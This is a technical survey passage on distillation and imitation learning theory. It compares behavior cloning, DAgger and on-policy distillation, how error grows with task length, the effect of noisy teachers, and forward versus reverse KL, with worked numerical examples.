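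The experiments also varied the loss function. In Walker2d and the driving game, students trained with mean squared error did about as well as students trained with log loss, and their performance showed a similar relation to H. This is expected for Walker2d because the student's actions follow a Gaussian distribution, for which the two losses are nearly the same. In Beamrider, training with squared error failed altogether, possibly for numerical reasons. The choice of loss did affect how well a developer could monitor training. Over one Walker2d run with log loss, the validation loss tracked the student's reward closely. With squared error, students with almost the same validation loss earned quite different rewards, though the Hellinger distance between trajectories still predicted reward well.

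Walker2d is not a strict test of the theorem because its actions are continuous. The student almost never matches the teacher exactly, so ρ is 1 and the bound gives no information. The theorem also does not rule out the exponential error growth that *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* describes for other continuous control tasks.

### Quadratic to linear through on-policy distillation

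Papers on language models often state that on-policy distillation reduces error from O(εT²) to O(εT), where T is the number of steps. Song and Zheng cite DAgger for this claim and give it as the main theoretical motivation for on-policy distillation. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* repeats the quadratic rate for web agents trained with log loss and presents training on the student's own states as the way to avoid it. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives an O(L²) worst case for a text of L tokens, assuming a total variation of at most ε per token on the teacher's text. It states this result for the total variation between whole texts, but that distance is at most Lε and can never exceed 1. The sum of the disagreements at each token of the student's own text is what can grow with L².

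The claim is correct as a comparison of two worst-case bounds, under conditions that the short version omits. As in the classical analysis, reward must accumulate step by step, and recovering from a wrong action must lose little reward. The claim also uses the same value of ε in both bounds, although ε is measured on the teacher's states in one and on the student's in the other. Song and Zheng also warn that the teacher's probabilities may be unreliable on a badly mistaken prefix, in which case the linear bound is not guaranteed to hold.

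A developer deciding between the methods has a budget of trajectories, not a fixed ε. With n trajectories, a deterministic teacher and one point per step, Foster and colleagues prove the following bounds, again without constants and logarithms:

| | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning with log loss | H·C/n | H²·C₁/n |
| DAgger with log loss | u·H·C/n | u·H·C₁/n |

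The bound drops from quadratic to linear only in the right-hand column, which does not describe transformers. In the left-hand column both methods are linear, and DAgger's bound is lower only if a wrong action typically loses much less than one step's reward. Both rows use the same loss, so the gap in the right-hand column comes from the states each method trains on.

A similar result holds for reverse KL. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, judge a student by the reverse KL between whole trajectories, without requiring that the student can represent the teacher. They find that when the student sees the teacher's full probabilities at every visited state, the best achievable guarantee is of the same order for teacher trajectories as for student trajectories. Their formulas contain no explicit H either, but they note that the constants can depend on H. If the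 KL at a single step can be as large as G, the constant in their main bound can be as large as HG.

Liu and colleagues also show that training on student trajectories can fail in a task of only two steps. The learner chooses between two candidate students, one nearly perfect and one bad. The bad one often visits a state where the good one would differ strongly from the teacher, though the good one rarely reaches that state. If training starts from the bad student, the good one has a higher loss on the bad student's trajectories, so the learner never switches. This happens whether the loss at each state is forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture of the two. Their remedy is to give less weight to prefixes that the candidate being evaluated would rarely reach.

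On-policy distillation nevertheless often beats supervised fine-tuning in practice, which *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) calls a central puzzle given the theory. It proposes that this happens because real teachers make mistakes. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behavior cloning's loss depended strongly on the horizon H when the student could not represent the teacher, and suggests that this limitation matters more than a shortage of data.

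Student trajectories can help even when the teacher is perfect and the student could copy it. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but its second action is easy to learn and corrects any first action. For an agent, the teacher might word its search queries in an intricate way, although almost any query would do if the agent reads the results properly. A student trained only on teacher trajectories has to learn the intricate pattern, and the number of trajectories it needs grows with the pattern's complexity. A student trained with DAgger can get the first action wrong, see what the teacher does next and learn the correction from a handful of attempts. In another example, a state the teacher never visits would reveal which of two policies the teacher follows. A learner that deliberately goes there finds out almost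 at once, while DAgger, which does not seek out informative states, still loses an amount of order H/n.

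## When the student cannot represent the teacher

The guarantee for log loss assumes that the student's model class contains the teacher's policy. This is usually false when a developer distills a large model into a small one, and such a student has to make some mistakes however much data it gets. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse the trained student can be than the best one available. Using the squared Hellinger distance D² between whole trajectories, they look for guarantees of the form

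$$D^2(P_S, P_T)\;\le\;C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(P_\pi, P_T)\;+\;(\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}).$$

C is the *approximation ratio*. If C grows with H, longer tasks can widen the gap between the trained student and the best available one, and more data will not close it. The bound on lost reward is proportional to C when the teacher is deterministic and to √C when the teacher samples its actions.

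### A rare task that decides the outcome

For log loss, C can be of order H. If the best student is at squared distance ε² from the teacher, training with log loss can return a student at squared distance of order Hε². Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with an example of three kinds of task and two candidate students. The figures below are for one setting of the example's parameters, with H = 100 turns.

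The teacher repeats one action throughout each task. Both students copy the teacher perfectly on common tasks, which make up 93% of tasks. On uncommon tasks (6.9%), student C is perfect, while student D gets the first action wrong one time in five and makes no other mistakes. On rare tasks (0.1%), D is perfect, while C has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong action at every turn. If one wrong action is enough to fail a task, C fails 0.1% of all tasks and D fails 1.4%.

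Log loss nevertheless selects D, and more data makes that choice more certain. On a rare task, C gives the teacher's trajectory a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which adds 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 to its loss, or 0.069 averaged over all tasks. D's mistake adds ln(5/4) = 0.22 on an uncommon task, or 0.015 on average. C has almost certainly failed after a few coin flips, but its loss includes all hundred.

The students' error rates don't depend on earlier turns, so it is easy to check whether another divergence would help. The table shows each divergence summed over the turns. Reverse KL would otherwise be infinite for both students, so its row assumes a teacher that makes an error once in a million turns.

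| Score | Student C | Student D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, summed over turns | 0.069 | 0.015 | D |
| Reverse KL, summed over turns | 0.622 | 0.157 | D |
| Total variation, summed over turns | 0.050 | 0.014 | D |
| Jensen–Shannon, summed over turns | 0.022 | 0.005 | D |
| D², summed over turns | 0.059 | 0.015 | D |
| D² between whole trajectories | 0.002 | 0.015 | C |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1.4% | C |

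Minimizing any of the five per-turn sums selects the worse student. If the teacher keeps to its usual action after the student slips, the sums are the same on the student's own prefixes as on the teacher's, so switching to the student's prefixes doesn't change the selection.

The divergence does matter in a more extreme version, where C takes the right action on rare tasks only once in a thousand turns and uncommon tasks make up 69% of the total. Forward KL penalizes C by ln 1,000 on every turn of a rare task and still selects D, which now fails 14% of the time. Total variation penalizes C by at most 1 per turn and selects it. A bounded divergence limits the penalty for giving the teacher's action a tiny probability, but one failed task still adds a hundred such penalties to the total.

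### Adding up by step or by trajectory

The general bound for log loss has the same two parts. Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is at most of order H·log W, apart from a factor that depends on the required confidence. W is the largest ratio between the teacher's probability for an action and any candidate student's. The factor H comes from how Hellinger distance adds up over steps. Apart from constants, D² between whole trajectories is at least the D² at any single step, averaged over the teacher's prefixes, and at most the sum of these averages over all H steps. This sum can therefore overstate the trajectory distance by a factor of H, as it does for student C.

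If a student can give zero probability to something the teacher does, W is infinite and the bound for log loss is useless. Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm:

$$\log\big((1-\lambda)\,\pi_S(a_t\mid h_t)+\lambda\,\pi_T(a_t\mid h_t)\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{H^2n}.$$

On average, this replaces the forward KL at each step with KL(P‖(1−λ)Q + λP), so it changes the divergence. With 1,000 trajectories of 100 turns, no turn can add more than ln 10⁷, or about 16, to the student's excess loss over the teacher. The approximation ratio is then of order H, up to logarithmic factors, for any class of students. The developer has to record the teacher's probability for each action in the data, which is possible when they run the teacher themselves.

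Applying the same kind of smoothing to the probability of the whole trajectory removes the factor H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an even mixture of the two trajectory probabilities gives a constant C. In the example, an even mixture at each turn gives candidate C an excess loss of 0.029 and candidate D one of 0.007, so it selects D. The same divergence formula applied to an even mixture over whole trajectories gives 0.0007 and 0.007, so it selects C.

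This loss is hard to train with. The gradient from one trajectory is the ordinary log-loss gradient multiplied by P_S/(P_S + P_T), where P_S and P_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to that trajectory. If the student gives each of 10,000 tokens about 1% less probability than the teacher does, this factor is around 10⁻⁴⁴, so the student learns nothing.

A second method with a constant ratio, the ρ-estimator, does not need the teacher's probabilities. It compares each candidate student with every other, and each trajectory adds at most 1 to a comparison, however badly a candidate predicts it. But it requires a search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for neural networks. The constant in the proof is also large, at 68. Since D² can't exceed 2, the guarantee is informative only if the best student's D² from the teacher is below about 0.03.

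Better algorithms may not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues study simplified language models in which only the final layer is trained. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm can keep the ratio much below a power of H for these models. Learning K tokens together can reduce the ratio to order H/K, but they prove this only for a two-token vocabulary, and the computation required rises steeply with K. The hardness result doesn't cover a student with access to the teacher's probabilities, so distillation might still avoid this limit.

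Liu and colleagues find a similar benefit from working with whole trajectories when reverse KL is the measure of success. They add up a candidate's per-step reverse KL along each teacher trajectory and cap each total at 1. B describes how much of a student's reverse KL can come from a few very bad trajectories, and it can grow with H. Without the cap, the approximation ratio can be of order B², up to logarithms. The cap reduces it to order B, which they prove is the best possible without more data. In the example with the slightly imperfect teacher, the capped scores are 0.001 for C and 0.069 for D, so this loss selects C. However, a trajectory above the cap provides no gradient, and they leave practical tests to future work.

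The growth of C also depends on the divergence used to judge the student. Measured by forward KL, D is the better student, and log loss correctly selects it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Xu, Yuan and Zhan that log loss has a constant approximation ratio under that measure. D scores better because forward KL between whole trajectories also counts all of C's coin flips, even though D doesn't fail less often.

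### A barrier for every per-step loss

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a lower bound that covers any loss summed over steps, including losses that use the teacher's probabilities and differ from one step to the next. In their construction, the teacher always produces the same unknown string of H bits. The student's policy at each step contains a guess at the whole string, and it fails on the one prompt that matches its guess. The best student uses the true string at every step and fails on one prompt out of 2^H. A learner that chooses each step's policy in order does not yet have the later bits, so it has to keep changing its guess, and each new guess adds another prompt on which it fails. On average, its squared distance from the teacher is at least H/8 times the best student's.

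The theorem therefore shows that replacing forward KL with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon or a per-step Hellinger distance can't remove the factor H. But the distances involved are tiny. At H = 100, the best student fails on one prompt in 10³⁰, and a rate a hundred times higher would still be negligible. The proof also gives the student separate parameters for each step, which a transformer doesn't have. The theorem covers at least one online method, Forward, which trains a policy for each step in turn, but Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other online methods can do better. The example with students C and D is more relevant to practice because its failure rates are large enough to notice and it doesn't depend on separate parameters, but it proves the growth only for log loss and similar losses.

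### How much of this growth to expect

The two-student example depends on a mix of tasks that changes with H. At 400 turns, uncommon tasks make up 28% of the mix, so D fails 5.5% of the time while C still fails 0.1%. If the mix stays as it was at 100 turns, log loss selects C for tasks of up to 22 turns and D for longer ones, so the failure rate jumps once, from 0.1% to 1.4%, and then stays there. A developer who measured failure against task length in one fixed environment would not see steady growth from this cause, unless many rare tasks each produced a jump at a different length.

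There is also a condition under which log loss avoids the factor H altogether. As Rohatgi and colleagues report, Foster and colleagues prove that D² is then at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\chi^2(P_T\,\|\,P_\pi),\qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum\frac{P^2}{Q}-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² is very large when a student gives a tiny probability to something the teacher does. It is about 10²⁷ for C and 0.017 for D, so the theorem correctly predicts that minimizing log loss will find a student about as close to the teacher as D is.

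The formula has no explicit H, but the divergence is between whole trajectories, so it can grow with H. If a student has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at every turn, whatever the prefix, the total is 1.01^H − 1, which is 1.7 at 100 turns and 52 at 400. Since D² can never be more than 2, the bound is uninformative at 400 turns. To keep it useful as H grows, the divergence per turn has to shrink at least as fast as 1/H.

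A low rate of mismatched actions is a weaker condition and does not remove the factor H. Suppose the only available student is the one from the earlier three-state example, which loses about RHε in reward despite an error rate of ε. No choice of training loss can help, because there is no other student to select.

For long agent transcripts, the best student may already be too far from the teacher for these ratios to be informative. If D² is only 0.001 at each token, whatever the prefix, the distance between whole trajectories after 10,000 tokens is 1.99 out of a possible 2. The student could still succeed as often as the teacher, since much of the difference may be in wording. D² accounts for every possible reward, including one that depends on the exact wording. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that covering every reward may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure, and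 they question whether their measure suits language models when the mismatch is large.

### Correcting a mistake the student cannot avoid

In Foster and colleagues' two-step example, the teacher's first action is hard to copy, but its correction after a wrong first action is easy. The example shows what a student can gain from its own trajectories. Suppose the student can never learn the first action and guesses among ten options. With DAgger, it learns the correction, which it never sees with behavior cloning, and succeeds in every task even though 90% of its first actions are wrong.

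Trajectory distances to the teacher are the same for these two students if both act correctly after a correct first action. Each has a D² of 1.37 and a forward trajectory KL of ln 10, or 2.3. With a deterministic teacher, both measures depend only on the student's probability of following the teacher's whole trajectory, so anything it does after a mistake has no effect. Forward KL on the student's own prefixes differs between them, because only the behavior-cloned student still disagrees with the teacher at the second step. In this case, changing whose prefixes the student trains on distinguishes the two students, which no divergence between whole trajectories could do on its own.

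*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes a related argument for robots whose sensors or bodies differ from the teacher's. Such a student will inevitably make some mistakes, so it must act in the environment to learn which ones are serious and lead to further errors. The paper also warns that a weaker student may be unable to "walk on a tightrope" as well as the teacher. DAgger does not remove that difficulty, because it still trains the student to take the teacher's next action at every state, even when that action leads back to a path the student may be unable to follow as well.

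## When the teacher itself makes mistakes

The bounds so far compare a student with its teacher, so a student that copies the teacher's mistakes counts as a success. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies when a student can do better than its flawed teacher. Recorded trajectories can become exponentially less useful for this goal as tasks get longer. Asking the teacher what to do in the states the student reaches avoids this exponential decline, whichever direction of KL the student trains on.

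### Noise on top of a clean policy

The paper assumes that a clean policy π* lies behind the teacher's behavior, and that at each step noise ν replaces it with probability η:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid h)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid h)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid h).$$

The student learns from π_η, but its score depends on how close it comes to π*. For example, a teacher agent might be able to repair software bugs but open the wrong file in 2% of its turns. The developer wants a student that makes the same repairs without opening the wrong files.

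If the developer only wanted to match the noisy teacher, the log-loss guarantee of Foster and colleagues would still apply, with no explicit dependence on H. A developer who knows η and ν can also aim at π* directly, by mixing the same noise into the student's probabilities before computing the log loss. With unlimited data, the best-fitting student is then the clean policy, π*. But this approach can take a lot of data, because the teacher carries out its noisy actions and each one changes the rest of the recording.

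### How mistakes hide the evidence

In an example based on the paper's proof, a task has 100 turns, and any mistake before the last turn is fatal. Two candidate students take the same correct action in each of the first 99 turns, but in the last turn one submits the repair and the other discards it. A noisy action is always fatal in the first 99 turns, and in the last turn it is a random choice between submitting and discarding.

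If the teacher made no mistakes, one recording would be enough to tell the two candidates apart. With η = 0.1, the teacher reaches the last turn in only 0.9⁹⁹ of its attempts, or one in 34,000. The other recordings are equally probable under both candidates, so they provide no evidence about which is right.

For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed grows no faster than (1−η)^−(H+2). The paper proves that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that uses only recordings, even if it knows η and ν. The table gives the factor by which the noise multiplies the bound on D², the squared Hellinger distance between the student's trajectories and those of the clean policy. Its last column gives the factor when the teacher labels the student's own states, which is (1−η)^−2. The table omits constants.

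| Noise rate η | Recordings, 100 turns | Recordings, 400 turns | Student's own states, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.002 |
| 0.02 | 7.9 | 3,400 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 46,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 |

Noise does little harm when η is well below 1/H, because most recordings then contain no mistakes. Unlike the classical H² bound, the growth of this harm with H hardly depends on whether a step is a token or a turn. A turn of L tokens contains no mistakes with probability (1−η)^L, so the chance that a whole recording contains none is the same whether steps are counted as tokens or turns.

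A developer who can spot the mistakes could also discard the recordings that contain them. At 2% noise, 13% of 100-turn recordings have no mistakes, so the developer would need about 7.5 times as many recordings. At 10% noise, only one in 38,000 would remain.

The example is a worst case because no mistake in it can be undone. An agent that opens the wrong file usually opens the right one a turn later. The rest of the recording is still useful, and the student may even learn from it how to recover.

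### Labels on the student's own states

Suppose the noisy teacher labels the student's own states, as in DAgger. No one executes these labels, so a wrong label at turn 3 spoils one training example, and the prefix at turn 4 depends only on what the student did. In the 100-turn example, both candidates always reach the last turn. At η = 0.1, the teacher's label there is correct 95% of the time, so a handful of attempts is enough to choose between the candidates.

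The paper's Theorem 7 generalizes this. On the states the student visits, one set of labels comes from the noisy teacher and another from the student with the same noise mixed in. If the two sets are close in Hellinger distance, the student's trajectories are also close to those of the clean policy.

Squared Hellinger distance is symmetric and, up to a constant, never larger than the KL in either direction. The bound therefore also holds with the smaller of the two KLs, which is the paper's Corollary 1. Writing $\pi_{S,\eta}$ for the student with noise mixed in,

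$$D^2(P_S,P_{\pi^*})\;\lesssim\;\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^2}\,\min\left\{\begin{array}{l}\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi_S}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta\,\|\,\pi_{S,\eta})\big]\\[4pt]\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi_S}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{S,\eta}\,\|\,\pi_\eta)\big]\end{array}\right\}.$$

The sums are the forward and reverse KL on the student's prefixes, which form the bottom row of the earlier table of sources and divergences. The factor in front of them does not contain H, but the sums can still grow with H if the student disagrees with the teacher at every step.

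Either sum can be smaller, depending on the student. In the first section's invented example, the forward KL was smaller for student A and the reverse KL was smaller for student B, so the bound gives no general reason to prefer one direction.

A small KL is also reassuring only when the teacher's labels carry information. As η approaches 1, the factor in front of the KL grows without limit. Piskorz and colleagues observed something similar when training with forward KL on science questions. Early in training, the KL was low in parts of the student's responses because teacher and student had both become almost uniform over the vocabulary.

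### The domination condition

The number κ in the bound comes from a condition called *domination*. At every action that either the clean policy or the student might take, the noise must satisfy

$$\nu(a\mid h)\;\le\;\kappa\,\big(\pi^*(a\mid h)+\pi_S(a\mid h)\big).$$

If both policies are deterministic, κ = 1 always works. Otherwise, noise can make a difference in a rare action harder to detect by adding that action much more often. Suppose the clean policy never deletes a file, the student deletes it with probability 0.01, and the noise deletes it half the time. Without noise, D² at this step is 0.010. With η = 0.1, the teacher deletes the file 5% of the time and the noisy student 5.9%, so D² drops to 0.0004, 25 times smaller. If the student's probability is 0.001, noise makes D² about 240 times smaller.

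Without domination, the bound on the student's own states becomes

$$D^2(P_S,P_{\pi^*})\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{1-\eta}\sqrt{H\cdot\min\{\text{forward KL},\ \text{reverse KL}\}}.$$

The bound now has an explicit √H factor. It also depends on the square root of the KL, so halving D² requires a KL four times smaller. The paper shows that the √H is necessary when Hellinger distance replaces KL. This weaker bound is probably the relevant one for language models that sample their output, since they assign small probabilities to many tokens. It is still the same for forward and reverse KL.

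### NAIL

The paper's main algorithm, NAIL, starts with equal weights on all candidate policies. In each round, it runs the weighted mixture for one trajectory and asks the noisy teacher for a label at every state. It then multiplies each candidate's weight by the H-th root of the probability that the candidate, with noise mixed in, gives to all the labels together. At the end it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. After n rounds the expected D² is at most of order

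$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},\qquad C=\ln|\Pi|.$$

Ignoring constants, recordings have the better guarantee at 2% noise (η = 0.02) and NAIL has the better one at 10% (η = 0.1). To reduce D² to a small target x over 100 turns without domination, the bound for recordings requires about 334·C/x² trajectories at 2% noise and 418,000·C/x² at 10%, while NAIL's bound requires 10,400·C/x² and 12,300·C/x². The paper's lower bound for NAIL's setting is smaller than NAIL's bound by a factor of about H/η, so a better algorithm may exist.

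NAIL requires the noise distribution to be known. A second algorithm, NAILGUN, requires only upper limits on η and on how often the noise produces any one action, but the clean policy must be deterministic. At each state, NAILGUN takes a weighted vote among the candidate policies, and the student takes the action with the most weight. NAILGUN's guarantee does not depend on the horizon H.

In its experiments, the paper trains neural networks by ordinary gradient descent and keeps one feature of these methods, greedy generation. The student always takes its most probable token when generating trajectories, whereas standard on-policy distillation samples each token. The loss compares the student directly with the noisy teacher, without mixing noise into the student.

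A student that perfectly minimizes this loss matches the noisy teacher's action probabilities. If it samples from them, it makes the same mistakes at the same rate, so its prefixes contain as many mistakes as the recordings. It can avoid those mistakes by acting greedily, as long as the correct action remains the most probable one.

### Adding 31 digits

In the first experiment, a small one-layer transformer adds 31 digits modulo 7 and writes the running total after each one. The teacher is almost perfectly accurate. In the noisy version, each total is replaced with probability 0.2 by a random digit, which is occasionally the right one. After the first wrong total, all later ones are random. Only 0.3% of the recordings contain no error.

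The students trained on up to three million problems, with three random seeds for each method. Under noise, both greedy methods reached perfect accuracy, while behavior cloning and both sampled methods learned nothing. The success of on-policy training therefore depended on whether generation was greedy or sampled, not on the direction of KL.

The argument about copied mistakes fits these numbers. The noisy teacher gives the correct total a probability of 0.83 and each wrong digit 0.03. A student that matched these probabilities would get through the first 30 totals without an error only 0.4% of the time if it sampled, but would never make an error if it decoded greedily.

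Without added noise, behavior cloning learned fastest. Greedy forward KL learned faster than either reverse-KL method, while sampled forward KL stayed near chance. Even in this setting, the teacher gave the on-policy methods random labels once the student's own prefix contained a wrong total.

The paper also varied the number of digits from 3 to 31 and the noise rate from 0 to 0.2, which is its closest test of how error grows with H. At η = 0.2, the share of error-free recordings falls from 57% with 3 digits to 6% with 15 and 0.3% with 31. Behavior cloning got worse once most recordings contained an error, although a little noise sometimes helped it. Both greedy methods stayed stable at nearly every length and noise rate.

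Mixtures of forward and reverse KL on greedy prefixes also solved the task every time. Without noise, more forward KL made learning faster. At η = 0.2, balanced and mostly reverse-KL mixtures were slightly faster than either pure loss. The best direction therefore depended on the noise, but it affected the speed of learning rather than whether the task was solved.

### School mathematics with an overheated teacher

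The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The teacher was Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which initially solved 9% of the test problems. The teacher solved 60% when sampled at temperature 1 (the "clean" teacher) and none at temperature 4 (the "noisy" teacher).

| Training method | Clean teacher | Noisy teacher |
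|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Well below the other methods | 0% |
| Forward KL, sampled trajectories | About 40% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, sampled trajectories | Somewhat below 40% | 0% |
| Forward KL, greedy trajectories | About 40% | Accounts differ |
| Reverse KL, greedy trajectories | Somewhat below 40% | Improved on the original student |

The paper's main text describes only greedy reverse KL as effective with the noisy teacher, but its appendix reports that greedy forward KL also raised the student above its original 9%. In a further test of mixtures, all improved gradually and performed similarly, with intermediate ones slightly ahead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that only reverse KL can withstand noise.

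The students also received different information from the teacher under the two losses. With forward KL, the student learned from one token sampled from the teacher at each prefix. With reverse KL, it learned from the probability the teacher gave to the student's own token. Suppose a teacher gives 99% to the right token and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 others. At temperature 4, the right token's probability drops to 0.3%, so almost every sampled label is wrong. But the right token is still 32 times as probable as any other, and the probabilities used for reverse KL preserve this ranking. A forward-KL student trained on the teacher's full distribution would also receive it.

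Temperature also differs from the noise in the theory because it changes all the probabilities together. In both experiments, the student writes a single answer rather than carrying out a multi-turn agent task, and it gets no tool output that could reveal a mistake or change what it can do next.

### Where the two directions come apart

Corollary 1 assumes the student's KL is already small. It does not cover how easily training achieves this, and several results suggest that the direction of the KL matters here. Liu and colleagues show that seeing only the teacher's probability for the student's own action can require far more student trajectories than seeing the full distribution. In the worst case, the number of trajectories grows almost in proportion to the number of possible actions. A label from the teacher reveals an action it prefers, whereas a low score for the student's action may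 only rule that action out. This could explain why the student learned faster with forward KL in the addition task without noise.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) finds a different problem with reverse KL. A small training step toward a better teacher can make the student worse. In a made-up example, an agent can make a full repair worth 1 point, a partial repair worth 0.5 or a useless edit worth 0.

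| | Full repair | Partial repair | Useless edit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before the step | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.505 |
| After a small reverse-KL step | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.399 |
| After a small forward-KL step | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.433 |

These are idealized natural-gradient steps, which measure distance by the change in the student's probabilities. Reverse KL strongly penalizes the partial repair because the teacher almost never makes it. Much of the probability removed from the partial repair goes to the useless edit. The forward-KL step moves the student in a straight line toward the teacher, so the student's reward rises in proportion to the teacher's advantage. If the student can represent the teacher and training continues, the student ends up matching the teacher under either divergence. The difference matters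 when training stops early or the teacher keeps changing.

Agrawal and colleagues also report better results than reverse-KL training on science, coding and mathematics problems. But their method also lets later disagreements affect earlier choices, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the direction of KL.

Forward and reverse KL can also lead to different final students when there are several teachers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) shows that the best student under forward KL averages the teachers' probabilities, while the best student under reverse KL takes their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. If there are two possible answers, and one expert gives the right one a probability of 99% while four uninformed teachers give it 50%, the student gives it 60% under forward KL and 71% under reverse KL. If the expert is instead paired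 with a single teacher that gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance, the student gives it 49.5% under forward KL and 1% under reverse KL. Reverse KL is thus less affected by teachers with no opinion, but more affected by one that is confidently wrong.

In this setting, the direction of KL can also change how task length affects the student's errors. Suppose the expert gives the right first step a probability of 99% and a second teacher gives it 50%. After a wrong first step, the two teachers continue identically. After the right one, they phrase things differently, and each further step multiplies the overlap between their continuations (the sum of the geometric means of their probabilities) by 0.9. The reverse-KL student takes the right first step 91% of the time when there are no further steps, but only 5% of the time when there are 50, because the teachers' continuations overlap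 so little after the right step and fully after a wrong one. The forward-KL student takes the right first step 74.5% of the time at any length.

Di and colleagues propose this effect as one possible reason on-policy distillation can be fragile over long responses. The effect occurs only if training penalizes earlier choices for later disagreement. The usual on-policy update treats the prefixes as fixed, so in this example its target would still be 91%.

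## Mass-covering and mode-seeking imitation when a task has several good routes

Both directions of KL are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. The contrast between mass-covering and mode-seeking therefore appears only when limited capacity, data or optimization prevents an exact copy.

*Modes* are the separate clusters of behavior that a teacher shows, such as two ways of fixing the same bug. Forward KL is *mass-covering* because it grows large when the student neglects something the teacher does. A limited student therefore spreads over all the teacher's modes and often over the gaps between them. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking* because it grows large when the student does something the teacher would not, so a limited student settles on some modes and drops the rest. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates this by fitting a single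 bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Forward KL gives a wide curve that covers all the peaks, while reverse KL gives a narrow curve on one of them.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that on a fixed set of prefixes, the gradients of the two KLs agree to first order once the student is near the teacher, so even the path of training is nearly the same. Suppose the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and the student with 0.61 and 0.39. Both KLs are then 0.00021. They were 0.230 and 0.466 for student A in the first section's example, which was much further from its teacher.

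Zucchet and Linderman also trained a single linear layer to store a next-token distribution for each of many contexts. With few contexts, forward and reverse KL produced almost the same entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. With more contexts than the layer could store, forward KL made the student's distribution wider than the teacher's, while reverse KL made it narrower. But with even more contexts, or with a teacher that spread probability over many tokens, reverse KL also made the student's distribution wider. Mode-seeking therefore depends on the task as well as the divergence, although reverse KL never raised entropy on average in their experiments with large language models.

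Other results suggest treating the two labels with caution. Song and Zheng cite a study of training on fixed teacher responses in which softening both models' distributions reversed the ranking of forward and reverse KL. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which examines reasoning in distilled models, finds that the extra gains from reverse KL shrink as the student gets larger. The paper suggests that a small student can reach the right answer through only a few continuations, so small shifts in probability affect it more.

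### One teacher, two routes

In an invented task with H turns, each turn offers two actions, left and right. The teacher picks a side at random at the start and keeps to it, and any run that mixes the two fails. A coding agent faces a similar task when it renames a field across ten files and either of two spellings would work, as long as every file uses the same one.

A student without memory goes left with the same probability p at every turn. Half of the teacher's actions are left, so forward KL is smallest at p = ½. The student then stays on one route for all H turns with probability 2 × (½)^H = 2^(1−H), which is 50% for two turns and 0.2% for ten. If the task instead gives a point for every turn before the first change of side, this student loses about H − 2 of the H points on average.

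The reverse trajectory KL is infinite for any p between 0 and 1, because such a student sometimes mixes the routes and the teacher never does. If the student always goes left, the reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69, because the teacher produces that trajectory half the time. That value does not depend on H, and the student always succeeds. So the direction of KL determines whether this student fails more often on longer tasks.

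*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the general rule for a teacher whose modes don't overlap. A student that copies one mode perfectly and drops the others has a reverse KL of −ln w, where w is the teacher's probability of using that mode. If the copy is imperfect, the total is −ln w plus the student's reverse KL from that mode.

Under this rule, the selected route can depend on the horizon. Suppose the teacher takes a hard route 70% of the time and an easy one 30%. The student can copy the easy route perfectly, but on the hard one it has a reverse KL of 0.1 per turn. Over H turns, the hard route scores 0.36 + 0.1H and the easy route 1.20, so minimizing reverse KL selects the hard route for up to 8 turns and the easy one for longer tasks. This could help a weak student that cannot reliably follow the teacher's hard route, provided the teacher sometimes takes a safer one.

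### Why the student's own prefixes matter here

In the two-route task, reverse KL doesn't make the student commit to one route if training uses the teacher's prefixes. To compare all four combinations of prefixes and divergence, suppose the teacher slips to the other route once in a million turns, which keeps every KL finite. On a mixed prefix, the teacher continues with the route taken more often so far, or picks either with equal probability if they are tied. The student still has a single p, which starts slightly above ½, and the updates treat the student's prefixes as fixed. The table shows how often the trained student stays on one route for ten turns.

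| Source of prefixes | Forward KL at each turn | Reverse KL at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's trajectories | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Student's own trajectories | 50% | Almost 100% |

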